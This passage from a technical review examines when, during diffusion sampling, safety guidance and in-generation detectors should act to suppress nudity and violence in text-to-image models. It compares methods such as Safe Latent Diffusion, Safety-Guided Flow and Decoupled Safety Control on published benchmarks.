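| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9% | 18.8 |

An ordinary negative prompt with the same list of terms gave 18%. The 9% for Max is roughly the detectors' false alarm rate, so the true figure may be much lower.

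FID worsens steadily from Weak to Max, but people did not notice a loss of quality. In a user study, 62% to 64% of judgements rated the protected picture as equal to or better than the unprotected one, with no clear trend across the settings. Neither FID nor the user study measures how much a particular unsafe picture changes, so Schramowski and colleagues rely on examples for that. In pictures with nudity, Medium tended to add a bikini and Strong something more like a dress. Weak removed superficial blood splatters but not severe injuries, and it could leave nudity in images that resembled oil paintings.

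Max often changed the picture about as much as a negative prompt does. This is because with λ = 1 almost every element qualifies for correction, and with s = 5,000 a difference of 0.0002 is enough to reach full strength. The method then loses its selectivity, and without a warm-up, it can change the layout as well.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of timing. From row to row, the warm-up gets shorter, the scale and threshold rise, and momentum usually increases, so any of these changes could explain the drop from 29% to 9%. Only a few example pictures vary the warm-up while keeping the scale fixed. They show that a longer warm-up preserves more of the composition, but they give no rates of unsafe content.

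### Starting at step 15 of 50

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Diffusion Models via Constraining Text Embeddings within Safe Regions*, give a more specific recommendation for a different safeguard. They train a vector that points away from unsafe concepts and add it to the encoded prompt. In 50-step runs of Stable Diffusion 1.4, they advise adding it from step 15 onwards. Starting before step 10 changed the subject of the picture, and starting after step 25 had little or no effect. They also advise against starting after two thirds of the run, because the picture has formed by then.

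This advice is also based on example pictures, and the best starting point varied between prompts. Li and colleagues suggest that some prompts lie farther from the safe region than others. If so, the prompts that need the largest correction also need an earlier start, and a fixed start at step 15 would fail on them first.

A comparison on adversarial prompts shows that results depend heavily on the direction in which a method steers generation. On 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity, 97% of images were inappropriate with Safe Latent Diffusion at its Medium setting, 95% with a negative prompt and 32% with a trained vector. On 250 prompts for violence, the rates were 83%, 81% and 12%. Better timing alone is unlikely to bring the first two methods down to the trained vector's rates.

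### What a delay preserves and gives up

With the same starting noise and a deterministic sampler, a protected run is identical to an unprotected one until the safeguard switches on. The partly formed picture at that step already contains much of the layout, and every later prediction starts from it. Delaying the safeguard therefore preserves the composition, even when the safeguard is crude. It also does less damage to images from harmless prompts.

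The recommended steps come from runs of different lengths, but converting them to noise levels makes them comparable. The values below assume Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule with evenly spaced steps, except those for the guidance interval, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues give directly as noise levels.

| Intervention | Starts at | Noise level at start | Noise level at end |
|---|---|---|---|
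| Ordinary guidance, Stable Diffusion XL | – | 5.4 | 0.28 |
| Negative prompt, Ban and colleagues | step 5 of 30 | about 6 | about 1.6 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Strong | step 7 of 50 | about 7 | 0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | step 10 of 50 | about 5 | 0 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Weak | step 15 of 50 | about 3.3 | 0 |
| Trained vector, Li and colleagues | step 15 of 50 | about 3.3 | 0 |

The starting points all lie between about 3 and 7, compared with 14.6 at the beginning of the run. This agreement between different methods is encouraging, but it is narrower evidence than it appears because the reason for waiting was always to preserve variety, background or composition. None of these experiments measured how the share of unsafe images changes when only the starting step changes.

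Delaying a safeguard is likely to do the most harm when the unsafe content is part of the layout. A late correction can still remove a small wound or a visible nipple, but a sexual pose or a body that fills the frame has largely taken shape by the time the safeguard starts, so removing it requires a correction strong enough to damage the picture. Momentum only partly compensates for the delay. For such content, some methods steer away from example images in the first steps, and others adjust their strength to what they detect during the run.

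## Pushing samples away from unsafe examples in the first steps

Delaying a safeguard works worst for unsafe content that is part of the layout, but a negative prompt has little to act on before the layout forms. A safeguard with a stored set of known unsafe images can start at the first step. It compares the predicted clean sample with those images and pushes the sample away from any it resembles.

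### Removing the unsafe part of an average

The Safe Denoiser, which Kim and colleagues developed in their work on training-free safe denoisers, uses the fact that the predicted clean sample D is an average. Some of the clean images that could lie behind the noisy array z are safe, and others are unsafe. Let q be the probability, given z, that the image is unsafe, and let D_safe and D_unsafe be the averages within each group. Then

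```
D  =  (1 − q) · D_safe  +  q · D_unsafe
```

and solving for D_safe gives

```
D_safe  =  D  +  q/(1 − q) · (D − D_unsafe)
```

A sampler that used D_safe at every step would generate only safe images, in the same proportions as the original model. The weight q/(1 − q) is the odds that the image is unsafe, so the push gets stronger as unsafe content becomes more likely.

In the earlier example with outcomes around −4 (safe) and +4 (unsafe), a state of 3 at σ = 10 has unsafe-to-safe odds of 1.27. The network predicts 0.50 and the unsafe average is 3.99, so D_safe = 0.50 + 1.27 · (0.50 − 3.99) = −3.93, which is close to the centre of the safe group.

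The exact formula doesn't require an active window, because the weight adjusts automatically. At the highest noise, z contains almost no information about the image, so the odds equal those in the training data. If 1% of the training images are unsafe, the correct weight at the first step is about 0.01. The theory therefore doesn't justify a strong early push against rare content.

Late in a run, the formula is correct but very sensitive to error. At σ = 1, a state of 4 has odds of about nine million, while D and D_unsafe differ by less than a millionth. Multiplying the odds by this difference gives a sensible correction of −4, but an error of 0.001 in the network's prediction would change the correction by about 9,000. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) makes the same objection to an earlier method, whose weights have this form and become extremely sensitive to estimation error when the unsafe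 outcome is nearly certain.

### Approximating with a few hundred pictures

Nobody can compute the exact weight for a large model. It requires a comparison of z with all the safe training data at every step, as *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) points out for a version of the method that generates text. Kim and colleagues instead use N stored unsafe images y₁, …, y_N:

```
D_unsafe  ≈  weighted average of the stored images, nearest ones weighted most
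weight    ≈  η · (average closeness of the run to the stored images)
```

The constant η replaces everything that depends on safe images. For text prompts, the method also sets the weight to zero when it falls below a threshold, so that apparently safe runs stay unchanged.

This approximation is reasonable at high noise, where D is also a blurred average. Near the end, D is a sharp picture, but the approximate D_unsafe is still a blend of a few hundred images of other people in other rooms. Subtracting it imprints their outlines on the picture. Kim and colleagues found that this "structural noise" damages fine detail, so they apply the method only in the first 22% of the noise schedule. In Stable Diffusion, that covers noise levels from 14.6 to about 4.7. The method stops roughly where Safe Latent Diffusion and the other delayed text safeguards begin.

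(Their appendix describes the same window as "later timesteps", because its numbering counts down from 1,000 during generation.)

With 515 stored nude images, the Safe Denoiser alone reduced the attack success rate on the MMA-Diffusion prompts from 96.2% to 63.3%. SAFREE, a safeguard that moves the encoded prompt away from unsafe concepts, reduced it to 60.1%, and the two together reduced it to 46.9%. Stored images can also cover things that a prompt never names. Given the prompt "If Barbie were the face of the world's most famous paintings", Stable Diffusion imitated Munch's *The Scream*, and four stored versions of the painting were enough to remove the style while keeping Barbie.

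The method helped less with a broad mixture of harms. With 3,000 stored images from seven categories, adding it to SAFREE lowered the average probability of inappropriate content from 0.153 to 0.144, but raised it for illegal activity from 0.144 to 0.161. The formula's guarantee also doesn't fully cover prompted generation, because the method corrects the prediction made without a prompt, and the sampler then adds guidance towards the prompt, which may still describe nudity.

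To stop an ImageNet model from generating chihuahuas, Kim and colleagues acted in the middle 60% of the schedule instead of the early window, and without a threshold. No chihuahuas remained, but the share of other images that a classifier recognised as the requested class fell from 76% to 14%. The experiment doesn't compare windows, so the drop may be due to the missing threshold as much as to the timing.

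### Keeping a minimum distance

Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Shielded Diffusion*, use a simpler rule. They surround each protected image y with a shield of radius r and correct the predicted clean sample only when it falls inside:

```
d = ‖D − y‖
if d < r:    D ← D + (r/d − 1) · (D − y)
```

With r = 60 and d = 45, the rule moves D by 15, to the edge of the shield. If D falls inside several shields, the method adds the corrections together. The method is certain to move D out of all the shields only if the shields don't overlap, because a sample midway between two protected images receives two pushes that cancel.

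The rule has no set window, but it is mostly active early. Kirchhof and colleagues used it to stop a model from repeating its own earlier pictures. Of the 452 runs they tracked, the rule was still pushing 40% after a fifth of the schedule and 21% after two fifths. The correction was usually less than 5% as large as the model's own signal.

This pattern is weaker evidence for an early critical window than it appears. The average of many pictures is closer to each picture than the pictures are to one another, by a factor of about 1.4 if the pictures are independent. At high noise, D is such an average, so it can fall inside a shield even when the finished picture would have stayed outside.

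The rule works very well against copies. Without it, 7.6% of the images from one ImageNet model lay within the radius of a training picture. Shields around all 1.2 million training pictures cut that share to 0.16%, but searching for nearby pictures raised the time per image from 2.4 to 13.5 seconds. Nudity is harder to block because, as Kirchhof and colleagues note, distance in the latent space mainly reflects colour and composition, so a nude figure in a new pose and setting may lie outside every shield.

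Early pushes also change the composition. When Stable Diffusion 3 generated 14 images of "a dog plays with a ball", the rule intervened in 10 of them, changing backgrounds, ball colours and sometimes the dog's breed. The other four were identical to the images generated without the rule.

### A common formula for both methods

Safety-Guided Flow, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, treats both methods as forms of one push. Kim, Kim and Park measure the closeness of D to a stored image with a kernel k, a bell curve of width b, and build a potential E that rises as D moves away from the stored images:

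```
k(D, y)  =  exp( −‖D − y‖² / (2b²) )

E(D)     =  constant − (2/N) · Σ k(D, yᵢ)

∇E(D)    =  2/(N·b²) · Σ k(D, yᵢ) · (D − yᵢ)

D  ←  D + λ · ∇E(D)
```

E is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between two sets of samples. Here, the sets are the single sample D and the stored images. The strength λ can change during the run.

With the same kernel width, this push has the same direction as the Safe Denoiser's. It can match the size of a shield's push, but only at one chosen distance. A shield pushes hardest near its centre, whereas the kernel's push is zero there, strongest at distance b, and down to about 5% of its maximum at 3b.

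In practice the push fades more slowly than this. The code in the paper resets b at each step so that k is about 0.05 at the typical distance of the nearest stored images. As a run moves away from them, the kernel widens, so the push weakens only in proportion to 1/distance and never stops completely, even when the run is already safe.

### Why an early push should count for more

To justify an early window, Kim, Kim and Park borrow barrier functions from robotics, where engineers use them to keep a planned path away from obstacles. A barrier function h is positive in the safe set, negative in the unsafe set and zero on the boundary. Let s run from 0 at the start of generation to 1 at the end, and let the state follow

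```
dz/ds  =  f(s, z)  +  g(s) · ∇E(z)
```

where f is the model's own drift and g is the strength of guidance. The theorem makes two assumptions within a margin δ of the boundary:

```
alignment:     ∇h · ∇E  ≥  μ  >  0
weak drift:    |∇h · f|  ≤  L · |h|
```

The first requires the push to have at least a minimum component towards safety. The second limits how fast the model can carry a run towards or away from the boundary. If L is constant, the theorem states that a run is at least δ inside the safe set by a deadline c whenever

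```
e^(L·c) · h(z₀)  +  μ · ∫₀ᶜ g(u) · e^(L·(c − u)) du   ≥   δ
```

The proof takes the assumptions to imply dh/ds ≥ L·h + μ·g and solves this inequality. The solution weights guidance at time u by e^(L·(c − u)), so earlier guidance counts for more. With L = 3 and c = 0.4, the weight is 3.3 at the start, 1.8 halfway to the deadline and 1 at the deadline. If the total amount of guidance is fixed, moving some of it earlier always increases the left-hand side. The poster for *Safety-Guided Flow (SGF)*, by Kim, Kim and Park, summarises this as "Earlier guidance is provably better."

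The intuition for pushing early is clearest when a run is on the unsafe side. The drift may carry it deeper at a speed proportional to its depth, so a small early push can make a larger one unnecessary later.

### Where the proof falls short

On the safe side of the boundary, the inequality doesn't follow from the assumptions. The weak-drift condition lets the model pull a safe run back towards the boundary at speed L·h, so dh/ds may be only −L·h + μ·g. The effect of early guidance then fades, so later guidance counts for more. Suppose a run starts on the boundary with L = 3 and a constant push of μ·g = 1. The theorem guarantees a margin of up to 0.77 by s = 0.4, but the run may reach only 0.23.

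The conclusion does hold if the drift moves each run away from the boundary, whichever side it is on, as happens after two alternatives have separated. In the example with outcomes at −4 and +4, a small shift near the midpoint shrinks until σ falls to 3.9 and grows after that. A push of fixed size therefore has the most effect around the split, as in the earlier table. This supports acting promptly once the alternatives separate, but gives no reason to act long before.

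Kim, Kim and Park concede that alignment is a limitation. They assume that the push points in the right direction near the boundary but don't measure whether it does. Pushing a sample away from 515 nude pictures may also push it away from beds, warm light and bare walls, and those changes wouldn't make a nude figure clothed.

They also call weak drift a strong assumption. They defend it by arguing that a run reaches the unsafe region only when little noise remains and the denoiser has little left to do. But if runs reach the boundary near the end, we can infer little from the assumption about the early steps in which they recommend acting.

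It is also unclear what "safe" means for a noisy state. The function h takes only z as input, not the noise level. If h describes what is visible, pure noise contains no nudity, so every run starts on the safe side, where the argument for early guidance fails. If h instead describes how the run will end, the boundary moves as the noise falls, and the proof has no term for that movement.

Switching guidance off at the deadline also assumes that a run that is safe by then will stay safe. This may not hold for adversarial prompts, which keep steering generation towards nudity for the rest of the run. Sammani and colleagues changed the prompt at about the midpoint and could still add accessories in half their runs.

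The case for the early window therefore rests mainly on experiments.

### Attack rates and quality

In the main test, Kim, Kim and Park used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps and the same 515 stored images. They added their method to SAFREE or Safe Latent Diffusion and kept it on for the first 40% of the schedule.

| Safeguard | ASR, Ring-A-Bell | ASR, UnlearnDiff | ASR, MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
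|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 | 0.809 | 0.962 | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| SAFREE | 0.278 | 0.353 | 0.601 | 25.3 | 31.0 |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 0.127 | 0.207 | 0.469 | 22.6 | 30.7 |
| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 0.051 | 0.164 | 0.423 | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion + Safety-Guided Flow | 0.228 | 0.353 | 0.297 | 36.8 | 28.1 |

Safety-Guided Flow's results are good, though its 0.051 on Ring-A-Bell means 4 images out of 79, against 10 with the Safe Denoiser. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new potential, because Safety-Guided Flow was active for almost twice as long and used a different kernel width.

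Stopping guidance early harms image quality less than applying it throughout. In a test with Stable Diffusion 3 and stored ImageNet pictures, FID (lower is better) was 29.8 without guidance, 36.8 with guidance throughout, and 31.8 with guidance in only the first 22% of generation.

Kim, Kim and Park also tested copying on a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that had memorised a small set of training images. They used those images as the stored set and again reported similarity at the 95th percentile.

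| Guidance | Similarity | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 41.19 | 31.78 |
| Throughout | 0.317 | 43.07 | 31.35 |
| Stopped early | 0.328 | 32.44 | 30.93 |

Early guidance achieves about 90% of the reduction in similarity that guidance throughout does, with a much better FID and a slightly worse CLIP score. Guidance throughout still prevents copies slightly better.

### Three tests of the active window

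To study timing directly, Kim, Kim and Park varied the active window in three ways, always together with SAFREE:

| Test | Active windows, as share of the schedule completed | Strength λ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal strength | 0–20%, 0–40%, 0–60%, 0–80%, 0–95% | 0.03 |
| Equal budget | the same five | from 0.03 for the shortest to about 0.006 for the longest |
| Shifted window | 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% | 0.03 |

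In all three tests and on all three prompt sets, the ASR was lowest when guidance covered the first 20% or 40% of the schedule. It rose as the window grew longer or moved later.

The shifted window gives the best evidence because it changes the timing of the guidance but not its strength. The comparison is also fairly even, since in Stable Diffusion the noise level falls by a factor of 2.0 to 2.9 in each of the five windows, so a correction of a given size to D should move the state by a similar total amount. The equal-budget test shows that concentrating the guidance at the start works better than spreading it out, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from acting early and how much from pushing harder.

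All three tests used far more guidance than the main experiment, where the strength λ was 0.0015. A strength of 0.03 is 20 times that, and the equal-budget test used ten times the main experiment's total guidance. Kim, Kim and Park don't report image quality for these runs. The best window could be different at the strength they recommend.

### Why a longer window can do worse

The equal-strength result is surprising because a window covering 80% of the schedule includes every push in the 20% window and adds more, yet more of the outputs are unsafe. The paper warns that guidance outside the critical window can harm quality, but it doesn't explain why the extra pushes should bring nudity back.

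One possible reason is that late pushes point in the wrong direction. Once a figure has formed, moving away from the nearest stored images may change the pose, lighting or background without adding clothes, and may bring the picture closer to nude images that the operator never stored. The copying experiment fits this explanation, because its stored images were exactly the ones to avoid, and guidance at every step gave slightly lower similarity than early guidance alone.

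Strong pushes can also drive runs into regions where the model has seen little data. *Signed Rectified Flow* (2026) reports this for constant repulsion in two-dimensional examples, where a weak push left samples near the unwanted groups and a strong one drove them into low-density regions. Later steps may then restore a familiar picture that fits the prompt, which in these tests asks for nudity. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that the Safe Denoiser had a higher ASR when it pushed every run than when it used a threshold to push only those sufficiently close to the stored images.

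The detector may contribute too. Late pushes at 20 times the usual strength probably distort the picture, which can cause NudeNet to give false positives or miss nudity. Repeating the test at normal strength, with a judge that counts ruined images separately, would help settle the question.

If misdirected pushes are the main cause, a safeguard that stops once a run is safe should work better than a fixed early window. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) sets the timing based on the current state of each run.

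### A result that seems to favour later steps

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) appears to find the opposite. It reports that intervening at "later diffusion timesteps" gives stronger safety effects and larger visible changes.

SafeDIG edits activations inside transformer-based image generators. At a chosen depth in the network, a sparse autoencoder represents the difference between activations for harmful prompts and for safe rewrites of them. During generation, the method either blends the activations towards a safe reconstruction or pushes them away from harmful features. On the I2P prompts, it reduced the share of unsafe images from 24.7% to 11.5% with FLUX.1-dev and from 45.7% to 25.7% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Edits in the middle layers transferred best to new kinds of harm. Every denoising step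 passes through all the layers, so this result doesn't show which steps to edit.

The claim about timesteps comes from a case study in the appendix, where "later" most likely refers to the total number of steps. Xue and colleagues name the best configuration as "Repel 0.6 + 50 steps", while their other case studies use 20 to 30 steps. They also report that images often become safer at later timesteps without any steering, which cannot be an effect of when the steering acts. The visible changes in the best result also support this reading, because ordinary people in suits replaced the zombies and a giant disappeared, whereas edits confined to the last steps usually change only texture.

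On this reading, a longer run gives the method more opportunities to act, and the result doesn't conflict with the evidence for early guidance. Even if "later" did mean a position in the run, the evidence would be thin, because the case study appears to use a single prompt about a zombie apocalypse. Xue and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not trace the effect to particular timesteps. To do so, they would have to keep the number of steps fixed and move the active window, as in the shifted-window test of Safety-Guided Flow.

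## Detecting unsafe content during generation and acting on what is detected

A safeguard with a fixed active window acts on the same steps in every run, whether or not the image is becoming unsafe. A monitor that checks the unfinished output can limit the safeguard to runs that seem to need it, or stop a run early to save the computing time of the remaining steps. However, the unfinished output reveals the least about the final image early in the run, when there is the most time to act.

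### What a monitor can read partway

Ordinary generation already produces three signals at each step: the predicted noise, the predicted clean sample and the activations inside the network. In-Generation Detection, the method in *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), passes the predicted noise from step 5 of a 50-step Stable Diffusion 1.5 run to a small classifier. At that step the predicted noise consists mostly of the random noise in the latent, so the classifier has to pick up a faint pattern.

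A picture would be easier to judge than a latent, but decoding at several steps is slow. *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the decoder with a linear formula that can be fitted on as few as 100 pairs of latents and images. FlowGuard uses the formula to turn the unfinished latent into a rough picture 128 pixels wide, then filters out the high frequencies, where noise still obscures the image. Its classifier trains on nearly finished pictures first and on noisier ones later. Classifiers built for finished pictures fail on unfinished ones. At step 20 of 50, one flagged every picture, and LlavaGuard flagged none from two of the nine generators.

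Two other methods read the activations. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2025) takes the network's features at step 10, just before its last cross-attention layer. Its detector, Wukong, reuses that layer's weights to measure how well each region matches words such as "sexual" and "violence". *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the activations with and without the prompt, both of which classifier-free guidance already computes. Its method, Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), records the average and the typical size of the difference in each channel at steps 5, 10 and 15. A linear classifier makes one decision from these values after step 15.

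### How reliability changes during the run

Wukong performs better than chance from the first step, as expected if some of the layout is already readable then. Liu and colleagues report its AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe run gets a higher score than a random safe one. Guessing would give 0.5. Wukong's AUROC exceeds 0.7 at step 1 and levels off within ten steps. At step 10 it is 0.95 on their own test set and 0.88 on the I2P prompts.

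CSTI also detects unsafe inputs better at later steps. At a threshold that falsely flags 5% of harmless prompts, it finds 88% of unsafe inputs for nudity and 85% for violence using step 5 alone. Using step 15 alone, it finds 92% on average, and combining three steps raises this to 94.5%. FlowGuard's F1 score rises from 0.75 at the noisiest steps tested to 0.95 near the end. F1 combines recall (the share of unsafe pictures found) with precision (the share of flags that are correct).

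In-Generation Detection breaks the pattern:

| Step (of 50) | Accuracy | False alarms when the detector finds 95% of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 26% |
| 10 | 84% | 35% |
| 15 | 81% | 54% |
| 25 | 84% | 42% |
| 35 | 88% | 30% |
| 50 | 90% | 21% |

The labels may be part of the reason. Yang and colleagues count every I2P prompt as unsafe and every COCO caption as safe, whatever the picture shows. But when Liu and colleagues generated images from I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion XL, only 32% were unsafe. A detector that separates the two collections with 91% accuracy must therefore be detecting something about the prompts as well as unsafe pictures. I2P prompts often describe artworks, while COCO captions describe everyday photographs, and that difference in style could be visible very early in generation.

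Wukong's training data only partly avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues added an equal number of harmless prompts from COCO to their own collection, so a difference in style could still help the detector. But they labelled their own collection by what the pictures show, generating ten images for each of its 7,640 prompts and having a vision-language model label every image. About 54% of these images were unsafe, but 90% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image. Whether an image was unsafe therefore often depended on the starting noise, which a prompt filter cannot detect.

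Li and colleagues ran three of these detectors on the same prompts, using five generators:

| Detector | Usual step (of 50) | Unsafe inputs found at 5% false alarms | False alarms on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Generation Detection | 5 | 76–91% | 16% |
| Wukong | 10 | 76–87% | 18–20% |
| CSTI | 5, 10 and 15 | 92–96% | 5–8% |

The last column covers only two of the generators, and all three detectors first received 200 examples of such borderline prompts. CSTI's own developers ran the tests, which gives it an advantage. They also counted an attack prompt as unsafe even if the attack failed, so the table measures how well the detectors recognise dangerous requests rather than dangerous pictures.

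This comparison does not include FlowGuard. Its accuracy at step 20, measured against human labels of the finished pictures, ranged from 74% to 91% across nine generators. It found between 65% and 94% of the unsafe pictures, and its other scores imply that it wrongly flagged 8% to 28% of the safe ones. It found the smallest share of unsafe pictures on Stable Diffusion XL and 3.5, two of the four generators whose pictures were not in its training data. However, an operator can add a new generator by fitting only the linear decoder, without any safety labels.

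Stopping a run early saves most of its running time. With CSTI, stopping after step 15 takes 61% to 72% less time than a full run. With Wukong, ending a 50-step run at step 10 would save about 76% of the time, based on its component timings. Wukong's classifier takes nearly as long as a denoising step, so running it at every step would almost double the time. FlowGuard's linear decoder cuts the time to turn latents into pictures from 8.1 to 0.2 seconds and reduces peak memory by over 97%.

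In Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, steps 5, 10, 15 and 20 of 50 correspond to noise levels of about 8, 5, 3.3 and 2.3. The delayed text safeguards start at noise levels between about 7 and 3, so a detector can trigger one of them in time. But Safety-Guided Flow worked best in the first 20% to 40% of the schedule. A system that waits for CSTI's decision at 30% misses much of that window, while one that acts on the step 5 reading makes more errors.

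### Why most early flags would be wrong

Researchers usually test detectors on sets that are half unsafe, but in ordinary use nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose that 2% of runs would end in an unsafe picture, and that a detector finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. For 10,000 runs, the numbers are:

| | Unsafe runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
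| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 6.7% of runs, and only 27% of the flagged runs are unsafe. On a test set that is half unsafe, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. The false alarm rate would have to fall to 1.8% for even half of the flags to be correct in ordinary use.

At these rates, stopping flagged runs also saves little computing time. If each flagged run stops with 70% of its computation still to do, the system saves 4.7% overall. Nearly three quarters of that saving comes from stopping harmless runs, whose users will probably try again.

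When a flag is uncertain, a mild correction is better than termination. If the correction is well aimed, the 490 harmless users get slightly altered pictures instead of none. The system can also let a flagged run continue and check it again later. If a second detector had the same error rates and its errors were independent, it would confirm 162 of the unsafe runs and about 25 of the harmless ones, so 87% of the final flags would be correct. The real percentage is likely to be lower, because a swimsuit that looks like nudity at step 15 may still look like it at step 35. The second check also lets 18 more unsafe runs through. Termination makes more sense where attacks are common, for example on an account that has already sent several adversarial prompts.

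The rate of false alarms also depends on how a system combines repeated checks. FlowGuard takes the highest score from all the steps it inspects. With four inspections and an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each, 19% of harmless runs would trigger at least one. CSTI instead combines its three readings into a single decision. Li and colleagues set thresholds on one group of harmless prompts, aiming to wrongly flag at most 7.5%. On new harmless prompts, the combined detector wrongly flagged 4.2%, while detectors that read a single step flagged 10% to 16%. The single-step thresholds therefore did not carry over even from one set of harmless prompts to another.

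### Finding the region before changing it

Several safeguards use detection to direct a correction instead of stopping generation. Detect-and-Guide, a method from 2025, learns text tokens whose cross-attention maps show where a harmful concept is forming. It then applies safety guidance whose strength depends on what it detects, whereas an ordinary negative prompt affects the whole image.

The method depends on its detector because a region that the maps miss gets no correction. Li and colleagues tested the detector separately, again with 5% false alarms. Depending on the generator, it found on average 55% to 84% of unsafe inputs for nudity but only 27% to 50% for violence. A nude body is a compact region with a recognisable appearance, whereas violence may depend on how two people relate to each other, which an attention map for one concept can easily miss. On harmless prompts that resemble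 unsafe ones, Detect-and-Guide's false alarm rate was about 8%, similar to CSTI's.

SafeCtrl also locates the unsafe content first and then suppresses it. SP-Guard estimates how harmful the prompt is, sets the strength of guidance accordingly and limits the guidance to the unsafe areas. Safe text-embedding guidance changes the encoded prompt during generation, using a safety score for the predicted clean sample. All of these methods need something to locate or score. Those that use the predicted clean sample can start at step 1, but the sample provides little information until it sharpens.

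### A rule for releasing the correction

*Decoupled Safety Control* adds a control layer to an existing safeguard, either Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE. There are two possible corrections at each step. One pushes directly against the unsafe content, and the other first removes the part of that push that would also weaken the prompt's harmless content. A correction qualifies if it is compatible enough with the prompt, overlaps little with the direction that preserves the prompt's content, and applies to a large enough part of the picture or text. The method applies the qualifying correction that best matches the evidence of unsafe content. If neither qualifies, only the underlying safeguard acts at that step.

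The added correction is (1 − ρ) · α · u, where u is the chosen correction, α a strength factor and ρ the degree of release. With p for the share of the run completed, the release rule is

```
ρ = 1                                  if no correction qualifies
ρ = 0                                  if one qualifies and p < 0.72
ρ = min( (p − 0.72) / 0.28 , 0.85 )    if one qualifies and p ≥ 0.72
```

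A qualifying correction therefore acts at full strength for the first 72% of the run. Its strength then falls to 71% of full when the run is 80% complete and 36% at 90%, and stays at 15% for the last few steps.

The results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are much better than those of Safety-Guided Flow:

| Safeguard | ASR, Ring-A-Bell | ASR, MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | 0.278 | 0.601 | 25.29 | 30.98 |
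| SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | 0.051 | 0.423 | 23.73 | 30.36 |
| SAFREE + Decoupled Safety Control | 0.025 | 0.167 | 20.95 | 30.36 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion + Safety-Guided Flow | 0.228 | 0.297 | 36.83 | 28.13 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion + Decoupled Safety Control | 0.089 | 0.169 | 32.68 | 28.65 |

On Ring-A-Bell, the improvement with SAFREE is two images out of 79. The MMA-Diffusion result is solid because it rests on 1,000 prompts and human judges agreed with it. Five annotators who did not know which method had produced each image rated 47.9% of SAFREE's outputs as unsafe with Safety-Guided Flow and 13.1% with Decoupled Safety Control. The extra computation adds only 0.16 seconds to the 4.94 seconds per image.

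*Decoupled Safety Control* acts for most of the run, yet it beats a method that stops after 40% of the schedule. This seems to contradict the finding that a longer window made Safety-Guided Flow worse. The results are consistent if late pushes fail because they point away from stored pictures instead of from what is in the current one. *Decoupled Safety Control* recalculates its direction at every step from the model's own predictions, so its late pushes can still respond to the current picture. But the two methods also differ in where their directions come from, how strongly they push and what they try to preserve, so the comparison doesn't show that timing made the difference.

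The model's FID is 25.04 without any safeguard and 20.95 with the method, so the controlled pictures are statistically closer to real photographs than the originals are. That is a welcome side effect, but it means that the method changes harmless pictures. It does so because its rules set no minimum for the evidence of unsafe content, so a correction can qualify in a harmless run too. The rules may also release too readily, because where the safeguard supplies a map of the affected region, the map's average value must reach 0.08, and a small extremist badge could fall below that.

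### Learning when and how strongly to act

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, leave these decisions to a small trained network. The image generator stays unchanged. Every fifth step of a 50-step run, the network receives summary statistics of the latent and the predicted noise, together with an estimate of how unsafe the predicted clean sample is. It also keeps a memory of earlier checks. Its output is a strength a between 0 and 1, which changes the predicted noise as follows:

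```
ε_new = ε_guided − 3 · a · d
```

The direction d is non-zero only where the user's prompt and a prompt for unsafe content push the same way, and it is never larger than the smaller push. When a = 0, generation continues as usual.

During training, the network receives a reward at each check for lowering the unsafe score, minus penalties for strong intervention and for moving away from the original run. The weight on lowering the score rises from 0.1 early in the run to 1.0 late in the run. At the end of the run, the network receives a further reward for a picture that is safe, attractive and faithful to the prompt.

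Han and Lee attribute this to late scores being more trustworthy, rather than to late corrections working better. They used CLIP features to measure how closely the predicted clean sample resembles the finished picture. The similarity passes 0.90 once 70% of the run is complete and 0.95 at 80%. A drop in the unsafe score at step 5 may mean little, because the score is based on a blurry prediction.

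In their test of attacks during the run, late correction was harder. Each run started with a safe prompt, and partway through, the attacker switched to an unsafe prompt and slightly altered the latent. With the learned policy active, 28% of pictures were inappropriate when the attack came 30% of the way through, 33% when it came halfway and 48% when it came at 70%, compared with 19% without an attack. Few steps remain after a late attack, so the correction has little time to take effect.

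The weighting could even train the network to act late, because lowering the unsafe score by 0.6 earns a reward of about 0.06 at the first check and 0.6 at the last. The final reward works against this by penalising an unsafe picture whatever the earlier scores were, and an early action can also earn credit for later improvements. Han and Lee don't report how the learned strength varies over the run, so it isn't clear which effect is stronger.

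On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method is modestly safer than SAFREE. Both methods produced 21% inappropriate images on ordinary I2P prompts, but on adversarial prompts the method produced 17% and SAFREE 20%. The method also had a better FID, at 15.8 compared with 17.1 for SAFREE. The ranking was the same with Q16, a detector not used in training.

### Windows hidden in thresholds

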